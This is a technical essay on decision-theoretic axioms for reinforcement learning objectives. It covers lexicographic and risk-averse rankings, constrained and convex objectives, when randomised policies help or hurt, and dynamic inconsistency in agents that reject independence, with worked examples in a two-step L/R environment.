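The example has no optimal policy under the demanding definition, but "always play R" is still the best policy from the start, although the agent may not keep to it after seeing heads. Under some other complete and transitive rankings, no policy is best even from the start. Suppose an agent chooses once between L and R, and a higher probability of L is always better, except that L for certain is worst of all. Playing L with probability 0.999 is then better than playing it with probability 0.99, and no probability is best. Rodriguez-Soto (2026) points out a related problem in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*.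 When a utility function combines an agent's several objectives into one number, there may be no optimal policy even with finitely many states and actions.

Consistency guarantees that an optimal policy exists, but some rankings that violate consistency also have one. The earlier goal of producing LL with probability at least 1/2 violates consistency, because mixing two tied lotteries with RR can make one strictly better than the other. But a lottery with a higher probability of LL never ranks lower, so a policy that maximises this probability from every history is optimal.

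### Two goals with no reward function

A ranking can be represented by an expected utility only if it satisfies all four classical axioms. A ranking that satisfies consistency but violates full independence or continuity therefore has an optimal policy, but no reward function can represent the ranking, even one that depends on the whole history. Colaço Carr and colleagues give two examples of such rankings.

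One example is a goal with an unacceptable risk. Let RR be an accident in the original L/R environment, and let LL, LR and RL have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. A lottery with no chance of RR scores its expected utility. A lottery that gives RR with probability $q > 0$ scores $\beta e^{q}$, where $\beta$ is below every utility. The paper omits the condition that $\beta$ must be negative. If it were positive, a larger risk would score higher. With $\beta = -1$, every risky lottery scores below −1, so it is worse than every safe one, and its score falls as the risk grows.

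LL is strictly better than LR. If we mix each half and half with RR, both mixtures score $-e^{1/2}$, or about −1.65, so they tie. Consistency allows this tie, but full independence doesn't. Continuity fails too. LR lies between LL and RR, but no mixture of LL and RR matches LR's score of 1, because every such mixture scores either 2 or less than −1.

Suppose a fault causes RR in 1% of episodes whatever the agent does. In the rest, the agent sees that there was no fault and chooses between LL and LR. Under this goal, the two choices tie when judged from the start, because both carry a 1% risk of RR. The optimal policy still chooses LL, but only because it has to be best after the agent has seen that there was no fault. Few real policies have zero chance of an accident, so someone who used this ranking to compare policies from the start would mostly be comparing risks and ignoring everything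 else.

The other example is a tie-breaking rule, a lexicographic ordering of two expected utilities. It could, for instance, rank lotteries first by lowest probability of RR and then by highest expected utility. This rule agrees with the unacceptable-risk ranking except when two lotteries have the same positive risk. In the example with the fault, it prefers LL to LR from the start as well. It satisfies full independence and violates only continuity.

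| Ranking | Consistency | Full independence | Continuity | Always has an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lowest risk, then expected utility | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unacceptable risk | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Probability of LL at least 1/2 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| L is good only if R and heads are certain | No | No | No | No |

### Objectives in order of priority

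Without continuity, preferences typically involve tie-breaking rules. In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved that preferences which satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence still have an expected utility, except that each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of one. We compare the expected lists lexicographically, using each later entry only when all the earlier ones tie.

*An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) explains why $n$ possible outcomes never need more than $n-1$ entries. An improvement is the difference between the probabilities of one lottery and those of a strictly worse one. By independence, improvements never add up to zero. A standard theorem about convex sets then gives a utility whose expected value is lowered by no improvement and raised by at least one. This utility is the first entry. The improvements that leave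 its expected value unchanged lie in a space with fewer dimensions, where the same argument gives the second entry. The lotteries over $n$ outcomes have $n-1$ dimensions, so the process ends after at most $n-1$ rounds.

The L/R environment has four histories and so at most three levels of priority. For example, we could rank lotteries by the probability that the first action is L, then the probability that the second is L, and then the probability that the two actions match. Two lotteries that tie on all three are identical, so a fourth level would add nothing.

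Economists used such rankings long before reinforcement learning researchers did. Blume and colleagues describe John Chipman's model of an investor who minimises the probability of ruin and, among equally safe options, maximises expected wealth. Chipman also considered people who first maximise their chance of reaching a wealth target, which could explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets.

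Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, apply Hausner's theorem to sequences of events. They add memorylessness, the axiom that a shared past doesn't affect comparisons between futures, in a form that also allows events after which nothing matters. As with a single utility, each event $t$ then has a reward and a multiplier on the future $h$, but now the reward is a list and the multiplier is a matrix. With two levels, unless $t$ is one of the events after which nothing matters, this means

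$$u_1(t \cdot h) = r_1(t) + m_1(t)\,u_1(h),$$
$$u_2(t \cdot h) = r_2(t) + k(t)\,u_1(h) + m_2(t)\,u_2(h),$$

where $m_1(t)$ and $m_2(t)$ are positive and $k(t)$ can be any number. The term with $k(t)$ does no harm because $u_2$ matters only when the expected values of $u_1$ are equal.

They state that a finite number of levels is always enough. But their sequences can have any length, so there are infinitely many of them, and Blume and colleagues note that infinitely many outcomes may require infinitely many levels. For example, suppose there is only one kind of event, so sequences differ only in length. Someone compares two lotteries by finding the greatest length to which they assign different probabilities, and prefers the lottery that makes that length more likely. These preferences satisfy all the axioms in the theorem but need a separate level for each length. If sequences have a fixed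 maximum length, a finite number of levels is enough.

Under the *Safety First* axiom proposed by Shakerinava and colleagues, one outcome, an accident, is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. If continuity holds among the safe lotteries, two levels are enough. The first is the probability of avoiding the accident, and the second is expected utility with accidents counted as 0. A reward therefore counts only if no accident follows. For instance, if the agent earns 10 now and then has a 10% chance of an accident and a 90% chance of earning 5 more, the second level is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 without discounting.

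Much of the standard theory carries over. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, if $m_1(t)$, $m_2(t)$ and the corresponding multipliers at any further levels are all below 1, some deterministic policy that uses only the current state is optimal from every state. To prove this, we keep only the actions in each state that are optimal for the first objective. Every policy that uses only these actions is equally good on the first objective, so we can choose among them using the second objective, then repeat the process for any further objectives.

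The multipliers have to be below 1 because an undiscounted first objective can let the agent delay forever. If the agent only has to reach a goal eventually, waiting one more step never lowers its chance of getting there. It can therefore wait at every step and never reach the goal, even though no single wait is a mistake.

The theorem doesn't cover the Safety First model, whose first multiplier is exactly 1 because a late accident is as bad as an early one. The conclusion still holds for this model if the second level's multipliers are below 1. An agent that always chooses an action with the lowest achievable accident probability also achieves that probability over the whole interaction, because putting off an accident forever is the same as avoiding it. Constrained problems, however, violate independence as well as continuity. Their solutions may have to randomise, and a policy that is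 best for one starting state may not be best for another.

In a known environment of fixed length, a designer can often get the same behaviour from an ordinary reward. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the designer can add the second objective to the first with a weight small enough that it only breaks ties. Suppose one option has a 1% risk and a payoff of 100, and another has a 2% risk and a payoff of 500. If the score is minus the risk plus $\varepsilon$ times the payoff, the safer option scores higher when $400\varepsilon$ is less than 0.01. Rodriguez-Soto calls a utility function *quasi-representative* if it has the same best policies as a preference relation, even if it doesn't reproduce the whole ranking. But a weight that works in one environment may fail in another where the options differ less in risk or more in payoff.

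The main objection to strict priorities is that hardly anyone holds them. Under Safety First, the slightest reduction in risk outweighs any payoff, so the payoff matters only when two risks are exactly equal, which estimated risks rarely are. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals which allow no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice. Payoffs would matter more often if similar risks counted as tied, for example those within one percentage point of each other, but this can destroy transitivity. Suppose three policies have risks of 0%, 0.6% and 1.2% and payoffs of 0, 1 and 2. The second is better than the first, and the third is better than the second, because the risks count as tied and the payoffs are higher. But the first is better than the third, because their risks differ by more than a point.

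### When the agent sees only part of the history

An optimal policy may need the full history, but most agents keep only a summary of it, which Colaço Carr and colleagues call a *feature*. For example, a chatbot's feature might be the last few messages. A feature-based policy must choose the same way after any two histories that have the same length and the same feature.

Such a policy can be optimal if, for each group of histories that look alike, some single action is optimal after all of them. This condition isn't necessary under consistency alone, although Colaço Carr and colleagues state that it is both necessary and sufficient. Suppose someone wants the two actions in the L/R environment to match, and ranks lotteries only by their best possible outcome, which is a consistent ranking. An agent that forgets its first action can toss a coin for its second, which gives it some chance of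 a match after either first action. The ranking treats any chance of a match as equal to a certain match, so the policy is optimal, although no single action is optimal after both L and R. With full independence, the condition is necessary, because any probability of taking a worse action makes the lottery strictly worse.

The condition is hard to check because we have to know which actions are optimal after every history. Colaço Carr and colleagues therefore give two requirements that are easier to verify and together guarantee an optimal feature-based policy:

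- The ranking of lotteries depends only on how often each combination of feature and action occurs, with any fixed weights on the different steps, and the ranking of these frequencies is complete, transitive and consistent.
- If two histories of the same length have the same feature, then each action leads to the same probabilities for the next observation, and the same action and observation lead to the same next feature.

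When both requirements hold, we can work backward through features instead of histories. The second ensures that all histories with the same feature at the same step offer the same choice of future frequencies. The past contributes a fixed part to the total, and by consistency, adding this part never reverses the ranking of the possible futures.

In the L/R environment, suppose the feature records only whether the agent is making its first or second decision. If the goal is to play L as often as possible, both requirements hold and "always L" is optimal. If the goal is to match the two actions, the first requirement fails. A coin toss between LL and RR gives each action the same frequency at each step as a coin toss between LR and RL, but the actions match only in the first. If the feature at the second decision also records the first action, the frequencies determine how often the actions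 match, and an optimal feature-based policy exists.

If the ranking of frequencies also satisfies full independence and continuity, the goal is a weighted sum of Markov rewards, which depend only on the current feature and action. The first requirement also allows goals without this form, such as minimising how often one action occurs and using a reward to break ties. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe the second requirement as a strong assumption. A chatbot that keeps only the last few messages would usually violate it, since what a user writes next can depend on much earlier messages.

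## Which objectives make randomising better, worse or indifferent?

An agent whose preferences satisfy consistency never gains by randomising, but many practical objectives violate consistency. A limit on average energy use can make a coin toss between two policies better than either one, while a penalty on variance can make it worse than both. The effect depends on how an objective's score $V(D)$ changes as we mix the lotteries $D$ that policies produce. Mixing here means draw-once mixing, and the scores rank policies from the start of the interaction.

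### Four shapes in a triangle

We can draw any lottery over three histories as a point in a triangle. Suppose LL is the best history, LR is in the middle and RR is the worst. Each corner of the triangle stands for one of them for certain, and the mixtures of two lotteries fill the straight line between them. An *indifference curve* connects lotteries that are equally good. Its shape depends on the kind of objective:

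- *Linear*: $V(pA + (1-p)B) = pV(A) + (1-p)V(B)$, as with expected utility. The indifference curves are parallel straight lines.
- *Betweenness*: a mixture of two unequal lotteries ranks strictly between them, and a mixture of two equally good lotteries is exactly as good as they are. The curves are straight lines but needn't be parallel.
- *Quasi-concave*: a mixture is never worse than the worse of its parts. The curves may bend around the better lotteries, so a straight line between two points on the same curve can pass through better lotteries.
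- *Quasi-convex*: a mixture is never better than the better of its parts. The curves may bend around the worse lotteries, so a straight line between two points on the same curve can pass through worse lotteries.

An agent with full memory and a fixed number of steps never gains by randomising if and only if its objective is quasi-convex. Any stochastic policy is matched by a draw-once mixture of deterministic policies. If we build that mixture by adding one policy at a time, quasi-convexity ensures that its score never rises above that of the best policy in it. If quasi-convexity fails, some mixture of $A$ and $B$ is better than both, so an agent that faces a single choice between $A$ and $B$ gains by tossing a suitably weighted coin. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, prove this equivalence for measures of financial risk. They call the property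 "mixture-quasiconcavity" because lower risk is better, which reverses the inequality.

Quasi-convexity is weaker than consistency. The earlier goal of producing LL with probability at least 1/2 violates consistency, but if two lotteries each produce LL with probability below 1/2, so does any mixture of them, so randomising doesn't help.

### Betweenness without independence

Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, replaces independence with betweenness. One family of preferences that satisfies betweenness is Chew's *weighted utility*, which gives each history a positive weight $w(h)$ as well as a utility:

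$$V(D) = \frac{\sum_h w(h)\,u(h)\,D(h)}{\sum_h w(h)\,D(h)}.$$

A lottery $D$ has score $v$ exactly when $\sum_h w(h)\,[u(h) - v]\,D(h) = 0$. For a fixed $v$, this equation is linear in the probabilities, so the indifference curve is a straight line. Its slope can change with $v$.

For example, suppose LL, LR and RR have utilities 1, 0.4 and 0, and RR has weight 2 while the others have weight 1, so the worst history counts double.

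| Lottery | Score |
|---|---|
| LR for certain | 0.40 |
| ½LL + ½RR | 0.33 |
| ½LR + ½RR | 0.13 |
| ¼LL + ¾RR | 0.14 |

LR for certain is better than an even chance of LL or RR. If we mix each of them half and half with RR, we get the last two lotteries, and the order reverses. Many people similarly prefer a sure gain to a gamble, but accept the gamble once both options become unlikely to pay anything. Independence forbids this reversal, but betweenness allows it.

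Dekel's general theorem treats each indifference line as if it belonged to an expected-utility ranking of its own. We draw a full set of lines parallel to it, and these determine an ordinary utility $u(h,v)$ that applies only at the score $v$. With the best history fixed at 1 and the worst at 0, a lottery's score is the one value of $v$ that solves

$$\sum_h D(h)\,u(h,v) = v.$$

Expected utility is the special case in which $u(h,v)$ doesn't depend on $v$. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) lists weighted utility and Gul's *disappointment aversion* as other special cases. Under disappointment aversion, outcomes worse than the lottery's value get extra weight.

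An agent that satisfies betweenness neither gains nor loses by tossing a coin between two equally good policies. Dekel points out that this matters in game theory because some games, such as matching pennies, have an equilibrium only if the players randomise. If a player's preferences are strictly quasi-convex, a mixed strategy can be worse than one of the deterministic strategies in it, so the player will abandon the mixture and an equilibrium may not exist.

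### Constraints on averages

Constrained problems are the standard case in which randomising helps. Suppose the goal is to maximise expected $r_1$ while keeping expected $r_2$ at or above 0, and the four histories in the L/R environment have the following payoffs.

| History | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | 0 |
| LR | 3 | −1 |
| RL | 0 | 1 |
| RR | 0 | 0 |

A lottery is *feasible* if it meets the constraint. We rank feasible lotteries by expected $r_1$, and we rank all infeasible lotteries equally, below every feasible one.

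As in the earlier example with output and energy, the ranking violates independence. LL is better than LR, which is infeasible. But if we mix each equally with RL, the mixture with LR is feasible and earns 1.5, while the mixture with LL earns 0.5.

Continuity fails too. RR is feasible and earns no reward, so it ranks between LL and LR, but no mixture of LL and LR is exactly as good as RR. LL on its own is better than RR, and any mixture that includes some LR has a negative expected $r_2$, which makes it worse than RR.

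The mixture ½LR + ½RL is the best lottery overall, and no deterministic policy can produce it. It earns 1.5, while the best feasible history, LL, earns only 1. In the triangle with corners LL, LR and RL, this mixture is the midpoint of the edge opposite LL. A line from LL to that midpoint divides the triangle in half, and the feasible lotteries fill the half nearer to RL.

This objective is quasi-concave because if two feasible lotteries each earn at least $x$, every mixture of them is feasible and also earns at least $x$. But if we ranked infeasible lotteries by expected $r_1$ instead of tying them, the objective would no longer be quasi-concave, because the mixture ½LR + ½RR would be worse than both LR and RR.

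No single reward of the form $r_1 + k r_2$ can replace the constraint and make the coin toss the only optimal choice. With $k$ below 1.5, LR is the best history, and always playing it breaks the constraint. With $k$ above 1.5, RL is the best, and it earns nothing. At exactly 1.5, LR, RL and all their mixtures tie, so the coin toss is optimal, but so is always playing LR.

Bowling and colleagues use a similar example but make a mistake about continuity. In their figure, $(r_1, r_2)$ is (1, −1) for LL, (0, −1) for LR, (1, −1) for RL and (0, 1) for RR. They correctly show that the example violates independence. ½RL + ½RR is feasible and LL isn't, but when each is mixed half and half with RR, both mixtures are feasible and the one with LL ranks higher. Their argument that the example also violates continuity treats RR as infeasible, although its $r_2$ is 1. With the figure's numbers, RR ties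 with ½LR + ½RR, which they rank above it, so continuity isn't violated. Using LR instead of RR as the worst of the three lotteries fixes the example.

An agent needs little randomness to solve a constrained problem. If a draw-once mixture of deterministic policies is optimal under $m$ constraints on expected values, then some mixture of at most $m+1$ of those policies is also optimal. Suppose the original mixture uses more than $m+1$ policies. Keeping the sum of the weights at 1 and the $m$ constrained averages fixed imposes $m+1$ linear conditions. With more than $m+1$ weights, we can shift some weight among the policies and still meet these conditions. The objective is also linear in the weights, so either this shift or its opposite doesn't make it worse. We continue in that direction until one weight reaches zero, and repeat until at most $m+1$ policies remain.

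González Hernández and Villarreal (2009), in *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes*, prove the same bound for long-run average costs with very general state and action spaces. Matching bounds hold for policies that use only the current state. For long-run average rewards in a finite MDP where every deterministic policy eventually settles into one recurring group of states, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that with $K$ constraints the agent never needs to randomise in more than $K$ states. With discounting, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that $M$ constraints require at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy uses. Altman's standard textbook, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021), has a section on the number of randomisations. The L/R example has one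 constraint, and the agent randomises once, choosing its first action at random and then always playing the opposite.

### The minimum of the averages and the average minimum

Multi-objective problems often combine several returns into one score, and it matters whether we average before or after combining them. Suppose the agent serves two people, Ann and Ben. LL is worth 4 to Ann and nothing to Ben, RR is worth 4 to Ben and nothing to Ann, and LR and RL are worth 1 to each. The designer cares about whoever is worse off.

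| Policy | Minimum of the two expected returns | Expected minimum of the two returns |
|---|---|---|
| Always LL | 0 | 0 |
| Always LR | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss between LL and RR | 2 | 0 |

The expected minimum attaches a number to each history and averages it, so it is an ordinary expected utility and randomising can't help. The minimum of the expected returns is the smaller of two linear functions. Such a function is *concave*, meaning that the score of a mixture is at least the average of its parts' scores. To see this, write $V(D) = \min(E_D[r_1], E_D[r_2])$. Then

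$$V(pA + (1-p)B) = \min_i \big(p\,E_A[r_i] + (1-p)\,E_B[r_i]\big) \ge p\,V(A) + (1-p)\,V(B).$$

The inequality holds because different people may be worse off under $A$ and $B$, so mixing the policies lets the strength of one offset the weakness of the other. The same formula describes worst-case objectives if the two expectations come from two possible environments.

Each score leaves out something people care about in fairness. If there is only one item to give away and it can't be divided, one person always ends up with nothing, so the expected minimum is 0 for every policy. A coin toss therefore ties with giving the item to Ann every time. The minimum of the expected returns is higher for the coin toss, but it is the same for the toss between LL and RR as for a policy that gives each person exactly 2. A designer who cares about both equal chances and equal results can add the two scores.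 The sum is still concave, so randomising can still help, but equal results now score higher than unequal results with the same expected returns.

### Why most risk measures discourage randomising

Two common ways to penalise risk take the *largest* of many linear functions, so the inequality runs the other way. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average return in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases, such as the worst 5%. If $G$ is the return, then

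$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(D) = \max_{\tau}\; E_D\!\left[\tau - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\max(0,\, \tau - G)\right].$$

The second is the mean minus a multiple $\beta$ of the variance. The variance is the smallest expected squared distance from any fixed number $\eta$, so

$$E_D[G] - \beta\,\text{Var}_D(G) = \max_{\eta}\; E_D\!\left[G - \beta (G-\eta)^2\right].$$

*Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions* (2009) gives both formulas in terms of costs, with minima in place of maxima. Once we fix $\tau$ or $\eta$, each right side is an expected utility and so is linear in $D$. Call it $f(D, \tau)$, and let $\tau^*$ be the best value for the mixture of $A$ and $B$. Then

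$$V(pA + (1-p)B) = p\,f(A,\tau^*) + (1-p)\,f(B,\tau^*) \le p\,V(A) + (1-p)\,V(B).$$

The last step holds because $\tau^*$ may not be the best value for $A$ or for $B$. So both objectives are convex in $D$. The average on the right can't exceed the larger of $V(A)$ and $V(B)$, so randomising never helps. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, give the same argument for CVaR and note that this property helps show that risk-averse MDPs have non-randomised optimal policies. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) derives the same property for a wider family of risk measures from an axiom about tossing a fair coin.

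Randomising can also do harm when the objective is the average of the worst half of cases. In an example from Delage and colleagues, one option loses 1 for certain, and another loses 2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise loses nothing. Both score −1. If a fair coin decides between them, the worst half consists of all the losses of 2 and most of the losses of 1, so its average falls to −1.25.

We can calculate exactly how much a variance penalty counts against randomising. If a mixture chooses one policy with probability $p$ and another otherwise, its variance is the weighted average of their variances plus $p(1-p)$ times the squared difference between their mean returns. Suppose LL has a return of 1, RR has a return of 0, and $\beta = 2$. A lottery that chooses LL with probability 1/4 and RR otherwise scores $1/4 - 2 \times 3/16 = -1/8$. This is worse than the score of 0 from always choosing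 RR, even though the lottery never returns less than RR. Many people would take this as a reason to reject the objective.

The same example violates independence, because LL is better than RR, but a mixture of one quarter LL and three quarters RR is worse than RR alone. Bowling and colleagues attribute the effects of a variance penalty only to temporal γ-indifference and suggest adding information to the state. Doing so can recover the optimal policy in their example, but no reward can reproduce the whole ranking, whatever information the state includes.

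Mixing policies can raise variance, even though investors mix assets to reduce it. *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) explains that these are two different operations. If two independent investments have the same mean and each has a variance of 1, putting half the money in each reduces the variance to 1/2. Tossing a coin to decide where to put all the money leaves the variance at 1, and would raise it if the means differed.

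Delage and colleagues worked out for which risk measures randomising can help. The table restates some of their results for scores where higher is better, and adds whether randomising can do harm.

| Score | Can a coin toss beat both options? | Can it be worse than both? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | No | No |
| A quantile of the return, such as the median | No | No |
| CVaR | No | Yes |
| Mean minus variance | No | Yes |
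| Mean minus average absolute deviation | Yes | Yes |
| Mean minus semi-variance | Yes | Yes |

In finance, quantiles are better known as *value at risk*. *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) notes that value at risk is neither convex nor concave under mixing. But a mixture's quantile always lies between the quantiles of the policies being mixed, so randomising cannot do better than the best of those policies.

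Semi-variance is like variance but counts only returns below the mean. Penalising it instead of variance can make randomising better than any single choice. Delage and colleagues give the example of a manager who can choose only one of five projects. Project 1 returns 0.45 or 0.59 million dollars with equal probability, and project 4 loses 0.10 or returns 5.39. On the mean minus the semi-variance, project 1 scores 0.52 and project 4 scores −1.13. The best single project is project 2, which scores 0.53. Choosing project 1 with probability 81% and project 4 with probability 19% scores 0.69. Including project 4 raises the mean from 0.52 to 0.92, and its large gains are not penalised because they are above the mean.

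Choosing between projects 1 and 3 by a fair coin toss also scores higher than choosing any one project outright. Project 3 loses 0.05 or returns 3.50 and scores only 0.15 alone, but the coin toss scores about 0.59. (Delage and colleagues give 0.57 because they put the mean at 1.225 instead of 1.1225.) If the manager could put half the money into each, the score would be about 0.73. Delage and colleagues prove that randomising adds nothing when a risk measure rewards diversification and the options can be split freely, so the manager tosses a coin only because the projects are indivisible. An agent is usually in the same position, since it can't carry out half of one history and half of another.

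### Rewarding exploration

Some objectives ask an agent to spread its visits over many states. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) studies agents that have no reward and maximise the *entropy* of their state visits, a measure of how evenly the visits are spread. If $d(s)$ is the expected share of visits to state $s$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s) \log_2 d(s).$$

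In the L/R environment, suppose we count only the state in which the agent makes its second decision, "after L" or "after R". Every deterministic policy reaches just one of these states, so its state entropy is 0. An agent that chooses its first action by a fair coin toss reaches each with probability 1/2, which gives the maximum entropy of 1 bit. This objective favours randomising because entropy is concave in $d$ and draw-once mixing averages $d$.

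The method in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* works for any sufficiently smooth concave function of the visit frequencies. In each round, it rewards the states that the current mixture of policies rarely visits, uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a good policy for this reward, and adds that policy to the mixture. In the example, if the mixture starts with a policy that plays L first, the next reward favours "after R", and the policies added later balance the visits to "after L" and "after R". The number of rounds it needs doesn't depend on the number of states.

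Researchers call this field *convex reinforcement learning* because they often describe it as minimising a convex function, although the score they maximise is concave. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) includes the popular practice of adding a bonus for random actions in this field.

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) relates these objectives to ordinary rewards. Any well-behaved concave function is the minimum of a family of linear ones:

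$$f(d) = \min_r \Big[\sum_s d(s)\,r(s) + c(r)\Big],$$

where $c(r)$ is a number that depends on the reward $r$ but not on the policy. This has the same form as the minimum of Ann's and Ben's expected returns, with one linear function for each possible reward. Maximising $f$ then becomes a game in which one player chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the reward. In one experiment, an agent had to maximise its reward while keeping the entropy of its visits above a lower limit. On a hard exploration problem it did about as well as bootstrapped DQN, a method that explores by tracking its own uncertainty.

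The opponent keeps changing the reward in response to the policy, so the paper doesn't show that a fixed reward can express these objectives, although its title could suggest that. If we froze the reward at the end of the game in the L/R example, "after L" and "after R" would earn the same amount, and always playing L would be as good as tossing the coin.

### One run or many?

*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects that the visit frequencies in these objectives are averages over infinitely many runs, while in practice an agent may get only one. In a single run of the L/R environment, the agent reaches either "after L" or "after R". The entropy of its actual visits is therefore 0, with or without a coin toss. If the agent repeats the run independently, tossing a new coin each time, the pooled visits gradually become more even:

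| Number of runs | Expected entropy of the pooled visits (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 |
| No limit | 1 |

The number of runs can also change which policy is best. Suppose the designer wants the agent to use both actions equally often and scores it by the entropy of its action frequencies. Over infinitely many runs, a coin toss between LL and RR uses each action half the time and scores 1 bit, the same as always playing LR. In a single run, LR still scores 1 bit, but the coin toss produces either LL or RR and scores 0. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* concludes that a policy chosen for infinitely many runs can be far from optimal when there are only a few, and gives an upper bound on the error.

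Scoring a single run also restores the independence axiom, because each history then has its own entropy and the objective is the expected value of that entropy. Some deterministic policy is therefore optimal, though its actions may need to depend on the states already visited. According to *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025), objectives for infinitely many runs can express more orderings of policies than objectives for finitely many runs, but only the latter can rank individual trajectories.

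With two or more separate runs of the same policy, randomising can help again, because the runs would otherwise be identical. In the table, two runs with a coin toss score 0.5 bits on average, and two runs of any deterministic policy score 0. If the agent can remember the first run during the second, it does better by going left once and right once, which scores 1 bit for certain.

Recent work continues on both kinds of objective. The objective in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is still a function of the expected frequencies. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites two papers by Santos, Sardinha and Melo, one on why the number of runs matters when the interaction never ends and one on planning for a single run. The choice between them depends on how people will use the agent. A designer who pools data from thousands of training episodes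 can reasonably score the expected frequencies, but a robot that will search a building only once needs a policy that covers it in that search.

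## What happens over time to an agent that rejects independence?

An agent can satisfy a constraint on average by tossing a coin, but once the coin has landed, the agent has to act on the result, and its original plan may no longer look best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem that a series of choices can serve someone's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well on its own. An agent that violates independence can face this problem even if its tastes never change and nothing unexpected happens.

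### A choice behind a gate

Koch and colleagues recount two experiments that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979. Most people chose $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also chose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. This is a version of the Allais paradox, because no utility function fits both choices. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice requires $u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000)$. The second requires $0.25\,u(3000) < 0.2\,u(4000)$, and dividing by 0.25 gives the opposite inequality.

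Suppose the first choice is behind a gate that opens with probability 25%. If the gate stays closed, the person gets nothing. If it opens, they choose between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. At the start, planning to take the $3,000 gives a 25% chance of $3,000, and planning to gamble gives a 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% chance of $4,000. So the person plans to gamble. But when the gate opens, they face the choice from the first experiment and take the $3,000. They have learned only that the gate opened, which they had already accounted for when they made the plan.

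The weighted utility described earlier can produce both choices. Suppose each prize is worth its amount in dollars and the outcome of winning nothing has double weight:

| Lottery | Score |
|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 3,200/1.2 ≈ 2,667 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 750/1.75 ≈ 429 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 800/1.8 ≈ 444 |

Weighted utility satisfies betweenness, so this person never gains by tossing a coin between two options. An agent can therefore reverse its plans even if it never prefers to randomise.

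The reversal depends on ranking plans by their overall odds. Koch and colleagues show that regret can also explain both experiments, if people mind missing a larger prize and each option has its own independent draw. But if a single gate controls both plans, they pay the same when it stays closed, so there is nothing to regret in that case. The difference between the plans is then a quarter of the difference between the options behind the gate, so a person who feels this regret plans to take the $3,000 and does so.

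### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* reviews three ways to act when a plan conflicts with later preferences. A *naive* agent does whatever looks best at each moment and doesn't anticipate changing its mind. At the gate, it chooses the plan worth 444 but later carries out the one worth 429.

It can also lose money for certain. Suppose the agent will receive the $3,000 by default if the gate opens. Beforehand, it pays $10 to switch to the gamble, because it values the gamble at 434 after the fee and the default at 429. If the gate opens, it pays another $10 to switch back, because it prefers $2,990 for certain to a gamble it values at 2,667. It ends up with $2,980 if the gate opens and loses $10 if it doesn't, whereas doing nothing would have left it with $3,000 or $0.

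A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices and considers only the plans it would carry out. It knows it will take the $3,000 if the gate opens, so it settles for the plan worth 429. But it would pay up to about $16 in advance to have the $3,000 option removed. If it pays $10, it has a 20% chance of $3,990 and otherwise loses $10. In every case, it ends up $10 worse off than if it had gambled without paying. An agent that maximises expected utility would never pay to remove an option here.

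A *resolute* agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, so it gets the plan worth 444 and pays nothing. But when the gate opens, it gives up $3,000 for a gamble that it would value at only 2,667 if it were choosing afresh.

Robert Strotz described the first two approaches in 1956 for consumers whose tastes change over time. Peter Hammond later gave the example of someone who wants to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, but who will want to continue once addicted. The naive person becomes an addict, the sophisticated one never starts, and the resolute one starts and later stops. The addict's preferences change, whereas at the gate the ranking of lotteries stays the same and only the odds change.

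### Arguments that violating independence is irrational

Hammond also argued that rational behaviour requires independence. His argument places two conditions on an agent in a decision tree, a diagram of successive choices and chance events. First, at every point in the tree, the agent chooses as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. Second, the lottery it ends up with depends only on which lotteries are available, not on how the tree is arranged.

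Suppose the agent chooses A over B, and this choice is placed behind a gate that opens with probability $p$ and otherwise leads to C. By the first condition, the agent still chooses A when the gate opens. If the gate is replaced with a single choice between $pA + (1-p)C$ and $pB + (1-p)C$, the same two lotteries are available, so by the second condition the agent chooses the mixture with A, as independence requires. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) returns to this approach and applies it to all finite decision trees, including the parts that remain after each step.

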